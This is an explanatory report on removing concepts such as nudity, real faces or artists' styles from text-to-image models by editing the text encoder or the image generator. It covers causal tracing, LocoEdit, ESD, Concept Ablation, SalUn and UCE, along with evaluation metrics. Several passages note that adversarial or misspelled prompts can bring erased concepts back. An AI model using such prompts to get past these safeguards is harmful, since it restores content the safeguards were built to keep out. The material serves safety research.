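# Removing a concept from a text-to-image model: editing the text encoder or the image generator

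## What are the two parts of the model that can be edited?

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion is the best-known one whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) anyone can download. It learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, so it can draw many things that its developers or other people would rather it didn't, such as nude bodies, the faces of real people, and pictures in the style of a living artist. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that released the early versions, states that the training data include adult material and that the model is unfit for use in products without further safety measures.

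Concept removal, also called concept erasure or unlearning, changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. The weights are in two networks: a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and an image generator, which turns those vectors and random noise into a picture. An edit can change either network, and the choice affects how reliably the concept stays removed and what else the edit damages.

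### From prompt to picture

When Stable Diffusion v1.4 receives the prompt "a painting of a cat in Van Gogh style", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list has 49,408 tokens and each prompt has room for 77, according to the settings file for a copy of the model's text encoder on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The tokenizer fills unused places with padding and drops any tokens past the limit.

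The tokens then enter the text encoder, which is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Its 12 layers add information to each token's vector from the tokens before it, so the vector for "style" depends on "Van Gogh". The encoder outputs a table of 77 vectors with 768 numbers each. This table is called the conditioning embedding, $c$, and in v1.4 it is the only information about the prompt that the image generator receives. CompVis kept CLIP's weights frozen while training the rest, so the encoder in Stable Diffusion is a ready-made component that is also used elsewhere. In the original design, described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues trained the encoder and generator together.

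The generator works on a compressed version of the picture rather than on pixels. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers per cell, about a forty-eighth of the data. Generation starts with a grid of pure noise, $z_T$. At each step, a U-Net (a network that first shrinks its input and then enlarges it again) takes the current grid $z_t$ and the conditioning embedding and predicts the noise in the grid. The sampling procedure subtracts part of that noise and passes the result to the next step. CompVis used 50 steps when it evaluated the model.

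Text meets image in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Let $\varphi$ stand for the image features at such a layer, one row per location in the picture. The layer computes

$$Q = \varphi W_Q, \qquad K = c\,W_K, \qquad V = c\,W_V,$$

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

Each location has a query (a row of $Q$) and each token has a key (a row of $K$). Their product, scaled by the key length $d$, measures how well the location and token match. The softmax turns these products into weights that add up to one, and each location receives a mix of the values (the rows of $V$) in those proportions. A location where the cat's ear is forming typically draws most on "cat", while locations across the whole canvas draw on "Van Gogh" for the brushwork. Every cross-attention layer has its own $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$.

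In ordinary use the U-Net makes two predictions per step, one with $c$ and one with $c_\varnothing$, the conditioning embedding of an empty caption. The sampling procedure combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, c_\varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, c_\varnothing)\bigr).$$

This is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). The difference in the brackets is what the prompt adds to the prediction, and the guidance scale $s$ multiplies it. At $s = 1$ the empty caption has no effect. The examples on CompVis' model card use 7.5. Ho and Salimans wrote the formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon(z_t,c) - w\,\epsilon(z_t,c_\varnothing)$; the form above, as in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), is equivalent, with $s = 1 + w$. Stronger guidance makes individual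 pictures better but less varied. To train the U-Net to predict without text, CompVis dropped the caption from 10 per cent of the examples in the later rounds of training. The empty caption also goes through the text encoder, so an encoder edit that shifts $c_\varnothing$ disturbs every picture, whatever the prompt.

After the last step the autoencoder's decoder turns the finished grid into pixels in a single pass.

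All of this fits into a short formula. Write $\tau$ for the text encoder, tokenizer included, and $G$ for everything after it: the U-Net, the loop of steps with guidance, and the decoder. The whole model is then

$$M = G \circ \tau, \qquad M(p) = G(\tau(p)),$$

for a prompt $p$. The notation leaves out the starting noise and the empty caption, both of which $G$ also needs. An encoder edit replaces $\tau$ with $\tau'$ and gives $M' = G \circ \tau'$. A generator edit gives $M' = G' \circ \tau$.

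The U-Net has 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million, according to a copy of the developers' notes on Hugging Face, so the encoder holds about an eighth of the total (excluding the autoencoder). In CompVis' repository *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the encoder's weights take up 492 megabytes, which matches 123 million parameters at four bytes each. The repository keeps the U-Net in a separate folder, so anyone can swap one file and keep the other. The division is less simple in newer generators because some use several text encoders at once, including the one that *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes.

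### Where the border runs

This report counts edits to the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ as generator edits. These matrices take only text as input and could be regarded as the last layer of the encoder, but they belong to the U-Net. CompVis trained them with it, each layer has its own pair, and they are stored in its file. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of removal methods, also puts cross-attention on the generator's side, but it counts some methods that intervene between the encoder and the U-Net as encoder methods. Here, an encoder edit changes only the weights of $\tau$.

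Within a single model, editing the U-Net can have the same effect as editing the text encoder. Suppose someone multiplies every key and value matrix $W$ in the U-Net by the same 768-by-768 matrix $A$, so that $W$ becomes $AW$. Since $c(AW) = (cA)W$, the model produces the same images as it would if the U-Net were unchanged and the encoder's output were $cA$ instead of $c$. The two edits differ when the encoder and U-Net are used separately, because an edited encoder brings the change to any other model that uses it, while edited key and value matrices affect only the U-Net that contains them.

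### What removal has to achieve

A concept, in this literature, is almost anything a prompt can ask for. Xie and colleagues list objects such as the Eiffel Tower, visual styles, abstract notions such as freedom, and sensitive categories such as violence and nudity. Call the one to remove the target concept. Many methods also name an anchor concept, a harmless one that takes its place, for instance "painting" for "Van Gogh". The edited model $M'$ then has to meet two demands:

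- for every prompt that calls for the target, $M'(p)$ does not show it;
- for every other prompt, $M'(p)$ is about as good a picture of $p$ as $M(p)$ was.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) includes only the first demand, removing the concept, in its formal definition and treats the second, preserving everything else, as a matter for evaluation. But either demand is trivial to meet alone. A model that outputs a grey square for every prompt has completely removed Van Gogh, and leaving the model unedited preserves everything else.

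Removing one concept conflicts with preserving the others because concepts share weights. A change that alters the model's response to Van Gogh's name also alters its response to anything else that depends on the same weights, and similar concepts are affected most. Kim and Qi warn that removing Van Gogh may distort other Impressionists. It is also unclear which prompts "call for the target". An edit that affects only the words "Van Gogh" will miss prompts that describe his paintings without naming him, and an edit broad enough to catch those prompts will probably also change some images it should leave alone.

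*UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for removal methods, tested the removal of combinations such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, which should leave both cats in that style and dogs in other styles alone. ESD, a method that retrains the U-Net, removed the combination in 91 per cent of test images. But only 5 per cent of images still came out right for prompts with the same style and a different object, and only 15 per cent for prompts with the same object and a different style. Unrelated prompts suffered far less, with 84 per cent of images still correct.

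Editing the weights is one way to keep a concept out of generated images. A service can also refuse or rewrite prompts, check finished images with a filter (CompVis supplies one with v1.4), or steer the denoising away from a concept during generation, for example by altering the guidance formula. These methods do not change the weights, and this report does not discuss them further.

### How researchers measure the two demands

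**Attack success rate** concerns the first demand. A tester runs $N$ prompts through the edited model and has a detector $f$ look for the target concept $t$ in each image:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{f(M'(p_i)) = t\}.$$

A lower rate is better. The name fits best when the prompts are adversarial, meaning optimised to bring the concept back, but the same count works for ordinary prompts. Kim and Qi call it the "Erasure Success Rate", which is confusing because a high value means the removal failed. The rate depends on the detector and its threshold as much as on the model, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same detector and the same prompts.

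For nudity and other unsafe content, testers usually take prompts from I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a collection of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote. Zhang and colleagues object that I2P has no ground truth for which images count as unsafe, so the result depends on which detector the tester picks. I2P also doesn't cover styles or objects.

**FID**, the Fréchet Inception distance, measures retention. A tester generates many images from harmless prompts, passes them and a set of reference images through an image-recognition network called Inception, and describes each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the network's features. The distance between the two sets is

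$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr),$$

and lower is better. Most removal papers take their prompts and reference images from COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions by human annotators. CompVis itself used 10,000 COCO captions to evaluate Stable Diffusion.

FID values from papers with different reference sets cannot be compared. ESD's FID of 65.55 on UnlearnCanvas measures how far its output lies from that benchmark's stylised reference images, so comparing it with another method's FID on COCO photographs would not show which method draws better. Methods can be compared within UnlearnCanvas, where UCE, a closed-form edit that computes new key and value matrices in one step, does much worse than ESD, with an FID of 182.01. The number of images also affects FID, so even two COCO values may not be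 comparable if their set-ups differ.

**CLIP score** measures the similarity between an image and its prompt, as encoded by CLIP's image and text networks. Higher is better, and COCO captions are again the usual prompts. Work on encoder edits has to compute the score with an unedited copy of CLIP, because otherwise the edit would change the metric as well as the model.

FID and CLIP score can both miss differences that people notice. When Podell and colleagues asked people to choose between images from SDXL and earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, SDXL's two variants together received 85 per cent of the votes, but neither score reflected the improvement. A small change in either score after an edit is therefore weak evidence that users would notice no difference.

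**UnlearnCanvas** takes a different route and counts recognisable pictures. Zhang and colleagues collected 20 photographs for each of 20 kinds of object and had an online service render every one in 60 artistic styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the result so that it could draw all the styles and objects on request, and trained a classifier to name the style and the object in an image. The classifier recognises the style of 98 per cent of the images that the fine-tuned model generates. Real art is much harder: with a classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of actual paintings, it was 57 per cent for images from another version of Stable Diffusion. After each removal they compute three accuracy scores, all of them better when higher:

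- Removal (the benchmark's "unlearning accuracy") is the share of images from prompts for the target that the classifier does not assign to the target.
- Retention within the domain is the classifier's accuracy on the other concepts of the same kind, such as the remaining 59 styles after the removal of a style.
- Retention across domains is its accuracy on concepts of the other kind, here the 20 objects.

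Methods with similar removal scores can differ in how much they retain. For styles, ESD and UCE both reach about 98 per cent removal, but ESD keeps 81 per cent within the domain and 94 per cent across domains, while UCE keeps only 60 and 48. SalUn, which retrains only the weights with the most influence on the target, removes less (86 per cent) but keeps 90 and 95. Removal and retention therefore conflict, though the amount of retention lost varies widely between methods. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that retention is harder across domains than within them. Their results support this for objects, where it holds for eight of the nine methods, and less clearly for styles, where three of the nine show the reverse.

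The removal score counts an image as a success whenever the classifier labels it as something other than the target, even if the image is ruined. When ESD removes an object, the classifier labels most of the resulting images "Sea" or "Trees", because they have become vague textures that look like waves or foliage. For the same reason, ESD's score drops when the object to remove is the sea.

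## Where in the model is the information about a concept held?

If a concept were held in a specific place in the model, that would be the natural place to edit. Researchers usually look for such a place with causal tracing, a technique from research on language models. It tests which activations (the numbers a layer outputs for a particular prompt) carry a given piece of information through the network. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted it to Stable Diffusion v1.4 in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

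### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Tracing compares three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model draws a prompt such as "airplane in the style of van gogh", and the researchers record the activations of every layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word embeddings of "van gogh", the vectors that represent these tokens at the text encoder's input, and the picture loses the style. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that a single layer gets its activations from the clean run. If the style comes back, that layer's activations are enough to restore it. For a layer in the U-Net, the researchers copy the activations at every denoising step.

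Basu and colleagues scored the pictures with the CLIP score. Write $x_a$ for the picture after restoring layer $a$, $x_{\text{corr}}$ for the corrupted picture and $p$ for the prompt. The effect of the layer is then

$$\text{effect}(a) = \bigl|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x_a, p) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{corr}}, p)\,\bigr| .$$

The second term is the same for every layer, so the first alone is enough to rank the layers. To set a threshold, people judged whether restored pictures matched their captions, using ten prompts per attribute. The threshold was the lowest average score among the layers that passed for all ten prompts.

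The captions covered objects (168 captions, such as a vase in a room), styles (560), colours (560) and actions (56, such as a tiger running). Basu and colleagues left out viewpoints and numbers of objects because the unedited model often got those wrong.

Each of the text encoder's 12 blocks contains a self-attention layer, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. Of these 24 layers, only the first self-attention layer brought the concept back when restored at the last token of the subject. This was true for objects, styles, colours and actions, and also in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

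When the text was corrupted, many of the U-Net's 70 layers could each restore the picture, but which layers worked depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. Most of the effective layers were in the second half, where the U-Net enlarges its input again. The other cross-attention layers had little effect, although the text enters the U-Net through them. This is probably because the rest of the cross-attention layers still receive the corrupted text, and together they outweigh the one clean layer.

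These results concern activations, but an edit changes weights. A layer's activations depend on everything the network has computed up to that point, so a layer can pass on an object's appearance without storing it in its own weights. In a further experiment, Basu and colleagues restored a single layer's activations in the first half of the U-Net and replaced the whole conditioning embedding with noise in every later cross-attention layer. In the examples they show, the right object still appeared. The restored activations were in effect a half-finished picture of the object, which the rest of the U-Net could complete without usable text input.

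Layer position may also explain some of the first layer's advantage in the text encoder. Restoring the first layer gives all the later blocks a cleaner input, while restoring a late one corrects only a small part of a vector that has already accumulated errors. But position can't easily explain the whole advantage, since tracing in language models such as GPT-J has tended to identify MLPs in the middle layers.

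### What the later encoder layers add

In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied what the text encoder's later layers contribute by generating images from intermediate text representations. They took the vectors after an intermediate block, applied the encoder's final normalisation step and passed the result to the generator. They did this for every fourth layer of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DeepFloyd. DeepFloyd's encoder is T5, a language model trained on text alone.

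Images from early layers contained the objects in the prompt but showed the wrong relations between them. For "A cake on a cloud", DeepFloyd produced a cake decorated with a cloud at layer 8 and a cake with clouds as frosting at layer 20. It put the cake on the cloud only at the final layer. Toker and colleagues call the early representations a "bag of concepts". A single object typically appeared between layers 4 and 16, while two objects with a colour each appeared only around layers 20 to 24. Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, while rare ones appeared mostly in the top layers. In a test with 30 celebrities, a human figure appeared first and a recognisable face only in the last layers.

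Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually, which is hard to reconcile with a single decisive layer. The conflict is milder for CLIP than for T5, because in Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP, the first meaningful picture of an animal already looked much like the final one, and later layers mainly refined it. Both findings can also hold in the same encoder. A repair in the first layer may be enough because the later layers then build the details and relations from a clean input. The generator was also trained to use only the encoder's final output, so a concept missing from an early layer's picture may still be present in that layer's vectors, in a form the generator cannot use.

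### Newer models and LocoGen

Only some models have a single decisive layer. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, and on DeepFloyd. Neither had such a layer in its text encoder. In the U-Net, only about 5 per cent of SDXL's layers could restore the picture, and no DeepFloyd layer had a strong effect. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues suggest that a single decisive layer arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself.

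LocoGen searches only the U-Net's cross-attention layers. It gives a few of these layers a different prompt, rather than repairing a corrupted run as causal tracing does. Let $c$ be the conditioning embedding of "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and $c'$ that of "a painting". A window of $m$ adjacent layers computes its keys and values from $c'$, and all other layers use $c$. LocoGen tries every position of the window and picks the one whose pictures match the original prompt least. For outdated facts, such as who the British monarch is, it picks the position whose pictures best match the updated answer. It uses the smallest $m$ for which the match passes a threshold.

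Basu and colleagues found that windows of two to five layers were enough in all five models. The table gives the first layer of each window.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney (a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion) | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
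| DeepFloyd | 22 | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | varies by prompt | 12 for the US president, 6 for the British monarch |

Five people rated the effect of the swap on a scale from 1 to 5, and 92.58 per cent of their ratings were above 1, which counts even slight changes as an effect. Ratings of 4 or 5 made up 87 per cent of the total for facts and 62 per cent for objects, but only 37.5 per cent for styles. The located layers therefore control who appears in a picture much more completely than they control its style.

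Cross-attention hardly mattered in the tracing but is decisive here because the two experiments measure different things. Tracing tests whether one clean layer can bring a concept back while the others receive corrupted text, whereas LocoGen tests whether giving a few layers a different text can keep the concept out. LocoGen also considers only the layers where text enters, so it can find where the words "Van Gogh" take effect in the U-Net, but not any weights elsewhere that produce the brushstrokes.

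### From a location to an edit

LocoEdit, from the same paper, changes the key and value matrices in the layers that LocoGen has found. It takes $N$ pairs of prompts, one with the target concept and one with the anchor concept in its place, and keeps only the vector of the subject's last token from each. Stacked as rows, these vectors form the matrices $X_{\text{orig}}$ and $X_{\text{target}}$. (The "target" here is the anchor, the thing to draw instead.) With $\hat W$ for the old key matrix, the new one minimises

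$$\lVert X_{\text{orig}} W - X_{\text{target}} \hat W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - \hat W \rVert^2 .$$

The first term makes "Van Gogh" produce the keys that "painting" used to produce, and the second keeps the matrix close to its old values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one step:

$$W = (X_{\text{orig}}^{\top} X_{\text{orig}} + \lambda I)^{-1} (X_{\text{orig}}^{\top} X_{\text{target}} \hat W + \lambda \hat W).$$

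The value matrix is edited in the same way. In OpenJourney, SDXL and both versions of Stable Diffusion, the edit made pictures match the removed style or object less closely, though the effect for styles was smaller in Stable Diffusion v2.1 and SDXL. On 320 prompts for everyday objects and places, the average CLIP score fell from 30.04 to 29.99 after style edits and to 29.40 after object edits.

LocoGen found layers in DeepFloyd that controlled the concept, but editing them with LocoEdit produced meaningless pictures. Basu and colleagues attribute this to DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5. In CLIP, a token draws only on earlier tokens, so the subject's last token holds most of the information about it. In T5, every token draws on every other, and later tokens also carry information about the subject. Remapping a single token's vector leaves the information in the other tokens, and remapping all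 of them could destroy too much other information.

A correct location doesn't guarantee a working edit, but it might make one more likely. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For each of 652 facts the model knew, they used causal tracing to measure how much information about the fact each layer carried. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, which edits one matrix in one MLP, at nine different layers in turn. If tracing were a good guide to where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where it measured the most information about the fact.

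The tracing results did not predict how well edits would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Hase and colleagues also tested three more editing methods and four more versions of the task, including one that erased the fact instead of replacing it, which is closer to concept removal. In these tests, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variance.

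Hase and colleagues explain that information builds up gradually over the layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing correctly shows where the information travels but doesn't determine the best place to intervene. They still see some use in tracing, which helped to show, for example, that the subject's last token is the right position to edit. They also caution that their results come from short factual sentences and fairly small language models.

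Hase and colleagues object that researchers often edit only the place that tracing recommends and take success as confirmation, without checking whether editing other places works equally well. Basu and colleagues did check this in 2023 for the first encoder layer, the layer that the encoder edits Diff-QuickFix and HiRM build on. When they applied Diff-QuickFix to the encoder's other self-attention layers, the concepts stayed in the pictures. This is better evidence for editing the first layer than the tracing itself. However, it covers one kind of edit to one kind of layer, with scores averaged over concepts, and a method that trains the weights might well succeed elsewhere. The comparison for LocoEdit is weaker. The 2024 paper reports that editing the located layers works better than editing all of them, but supports this with example pictures rather than counts.

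Research on memorised pictures, training images that a model reproduces almost exactly, gives another reason for doubt. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced such pictures to individual neurons, and *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) traced them to a compact set of weights that was similar across different groups of prompts. Both proposed pruning, which disables the located parts. *Finding DoRI* (2025) then showed that pruning does not remove the pictures, at least without lowering overall image quality. Prompt embeddings that trigger the same picture lie far apart and can activate the model differently, and different pruning methods do not consistently select the same weights for a given picture. Fine-tuning the model without assuming where the picture is stored worked better. This result may not apply to concepts, because a memorised picture is much more specific than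 a style or a kind of object, but it shows that a locating method can produce consistent results and still miss other ways the model can generate the same image.

LocoGen's search method has to change for the newest generators. It relies on every cross-attention layer receiving the same conditioning embedding, but SD3.5 and FLUX, two diffusion transformers, update text and image features together from block to block. To use LocoEdit on these models, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) set the keys and values to zero in three consecutive layers at a time and measured how far the CLIP score fell on 100 random COCO captions. The largest drops came at layers 18 to 20 in SD3.5 and 1 to 3 in FLUX. Because the captions are random, this procedure finds layers that matter for prompts in general and doesn't show that a particular concept, such as Van Gogh, depends on them.

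None of these methods locates the ability to draw the concept. The text encoder only supplies vectors for "Van Gogh", and the generator turns them into swirling skies and thick brushstrokes. Editing the encoder changes which vectors the name produces, but not how the generator responds to any given vector. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the concept remains in the U-Net after a Diff-QuickFix edit, so an optimised prompt could still make the model draw it.

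## How is a concept removed by editing the image generator?

An image generator can be retrained from scratch without pictures of the concept. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this for explicit images, using 150,000 hours of GPU time, but the new model still drew nudity. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that it produced 417 images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Generator edits start from the trained network instead. Some retrain part of its weights, some compute new weights directly from text embeddings, and others add small modules that alter the output only when the prompt calls for the concept.

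### Retraining the weights

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method that Gandikota and colleagues propose, trains a copy of the U-Net to steer away from the target concept whenever the prompt names it. The original U-Net supplies the training signal. Let $P^*(x)$ be the probability that the original model generates the picture $x$, and $P^*(c \mid x)$ the probability that $x$ shows the concept $c$. The edited model should generate a picture less often the more clearly it shows the concept:

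$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(c \mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the removal. By Bayes' rule, $P^*(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $P^*(x \mid c)/P^*(x)$. A diffusion model's noise prediction corresponds to the gradient of a log probability, so taking logarithms and gradients turns the formula into a goal for the noise prediction:

$$\epsilon_{\text{goal}} = \epsilon^*(z_t, c_\varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon^*(z_t, c) - \epsilon^*(z_t, c_\varnothing)\bigr).$$

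The training loss is the squared distance between this goal and the copy's own prediction:

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2 .$$

The bracket in the goal is the same difference that classifier-free guidance multiplies by $s$ and adds, but ESD subtracts it. If the copy's prediction for the empty caption stays the same, guidance on the edited model gives

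$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon^*(z_t, c_\varnothing) - s\,\eta\,\bigl(\epsilon^*(z_t, c) - \epsilon^*(z_t, c_\varnothing)\bigr).$$

At $\eta = 1$, the words "Van Gogh" therefore push the prediction away from his style as strongly as they used to push it towards the style.

ESD needs only the concept's name to train a copy of the U-Net. At each of 1,000 training steps, the copy generates a partly denoised picture from the name. The original U-Net then predicts the noise in that picture with and without the name, and the optimiser moves the copy's prediction towards a target computed from those two predictions.

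The damage depends on which weights the optimiser may change. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh, ESD-u also removed parts of his style from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x left those pictures almost unchanged. They explain that cross-attention responds to the words of the prompt, whereas the other layers help to draw a thing even if the prompt doesn't mention it. For nudity they prefer ESD-u, because many prompts that don't mention nudity still produce nude bodies. Later papers use the names inconsistently. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), for example, describes ESD-u as training all parameters, so two results for "ESD-u" may come from different edits.

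ESD's loss specifies what to move away from but not what to generate instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to turn the target into something completely unrelated, which fits the vague sea and forest textures in UnlearnCanvas. *CRCE* (2025) points out that the loss also contains nothing to protect other concepts, whether or not they are similar to the target.

Concept Ablation specifies a replacement. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train the model to respond to the target, such as "Grumpy Cat" (a well-known internet cat), as it responds to an anchor, such as "cat". With $c$ for a prompt containing the target and $c'$ for the same prompt with the anchor, the loss is

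$$L_{\text{abl}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c')] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \rVert\,\bigr].$$

Here $z_t$ is a noisy picture of an ordinary cat and $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level. The stop-gradient sg makes the optimiser treat the anchor's prediction as fixed, so that the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" moves towards the one for "cat" and not the reverse. Since "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", training could still change how the model draws ordinary cats. To prevent this, Kumari and colleagues add the usual diffusion training loss on the anchor pictures.

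Kumari and colleagues used other models to make their training data. For Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, used the unedited generator to draw 1,000 pictures from them, and then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. For styles, they collected captions similar to the word "painting" and added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh". They also tried ordinary training on pictures of random cats labelled "Grumpy Cat", but this took longer to work and did more harm to similar concepts. Maximising the training loss on pictures of the target harmed those concepts even more.

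Kumari and colleagues compared editing the key and value matrices, the whole U-Net, and the word embeddings in the text encoder. When they edited only the word embeddings, small spelling mistakes in the prompt were enough to bring the concept back. Editing the key and value matrices was more robust to misspellings but did slightly more damage to similar concepts. Such damage is also the main criticism in *All but One*, while Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, report that distant concepts change too.

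SalUn chooses the weights to change by measuring how sensitive the model's loss on the target is to each of them. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, start with a set of pictures of the target, $D_f$, and compute the gradient of the usual training loss $\ell$ on it. A weight may change only if its gradient is large:

$$m = \mathbb{1}\bigl(\lvert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; D_f) \rvert \ge \gamma\bigr).$$

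With the median gradient as the threshold $\gamma$, half of the weights stay fixed. The optimiser then adjusts the other half to minimise

$$L_{\text{SalUn}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c') - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \rVert^2 + \beta\,\ell(\theta; D_r),$$

where $c'$ is a different concept and $D_r$ is a set of pictures of things the model should still be able to draw. The first term makes the model respond to the target's name as it responds to the other concept, and the second repeats ordinary training on the pictures to keep.

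To test whether the choice of weights matters, Fan and colleagues replaced the mask with a random one in a small model that draws ten classes of object. With the random mask, the removed class sometimes came out as noise and some of the other classes got worse. The method comes from machine unlearning, a field that tries to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples. It therefore needs pictures of both the target and what to keep, which is more data than ESD needs. For nudity or a style, nobody knows exactly which training pictures the model learned the concept from, so $D_f$ can only be a sample. $D_r$ is also a sample, and concepts it does not cover have no direct protection.

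### Computing new matrices in one step

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) computes its new key and value matrices from text embeddings, without training, and Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, report that an edit takes less than a minute. Let $W_0$ be one of the old matrices and $W$ its replacement. It is convenient here to write embeddings as columns, so that an embedding $c$ produces the key or value $Wc$. The set $E$ contains the embeddings $c_i$ to erase, each with an anchor $c_i^*$, and $P$ contains the embeddings $c_j$ to preserve. In the version that Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use, $W$ minimises

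$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_0 c_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert W - W_0 \rVert_F^2 .$$

The first sum and the last term, called a ridge term, match the two terms of LocoEdit's objective. LocoEdit has no counterpart to the second sum, which holds the preserved concepts in place. The minimum is again where the derivative is zero:

$$\sum_{i \in E} (W c_i - W_0 c_i^*)\,c_i^{\top} + \lambda_1 \sum_{j \in P} (W - W_0)\,c_j c_j^{\top} + \lambda_2 (W - W_0) = 0 .$$

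Moving everything with $W$ to the left gives $WA = W_0B$, with

$$A = \sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \lambda_1 \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top} + \lambda_2 I, \qquad B = \sum_{i \in E} c_i^* c_i^{\top} + \lambda_1 \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top} + \lambda_2 I,$$

and therefore

$$W = W_0\,B\,A^{-1}.$$

The main formula in the UCE paper has no ridge term. Without one, $A$ has an inverse only if the embeddings in $E$ and $P$ together span all 768 dimensions. The ridge term guarantees that $A$ has an inverse, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes. *SPEED* (2025) also adds a ridge term to UCE's solution.

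A small example shows what the calculation does and what it misses. Suppose embeddings have three components, the old matrix is the identity, and $e_1, e_2, e_3$ are the unit vectors. The target is $e_1$ ("Van Gogh"), the anchor is $e_2$ ("painting"), and the only preserved concept is also $e_2$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = \lambda$,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\lambda & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1+\lambda & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \lambda \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1+\lambda & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \lambda \end{pmatrix}.$$

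As $\lambda$ tends to zero, the new matrix becomes

$$W = B A^{-1} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

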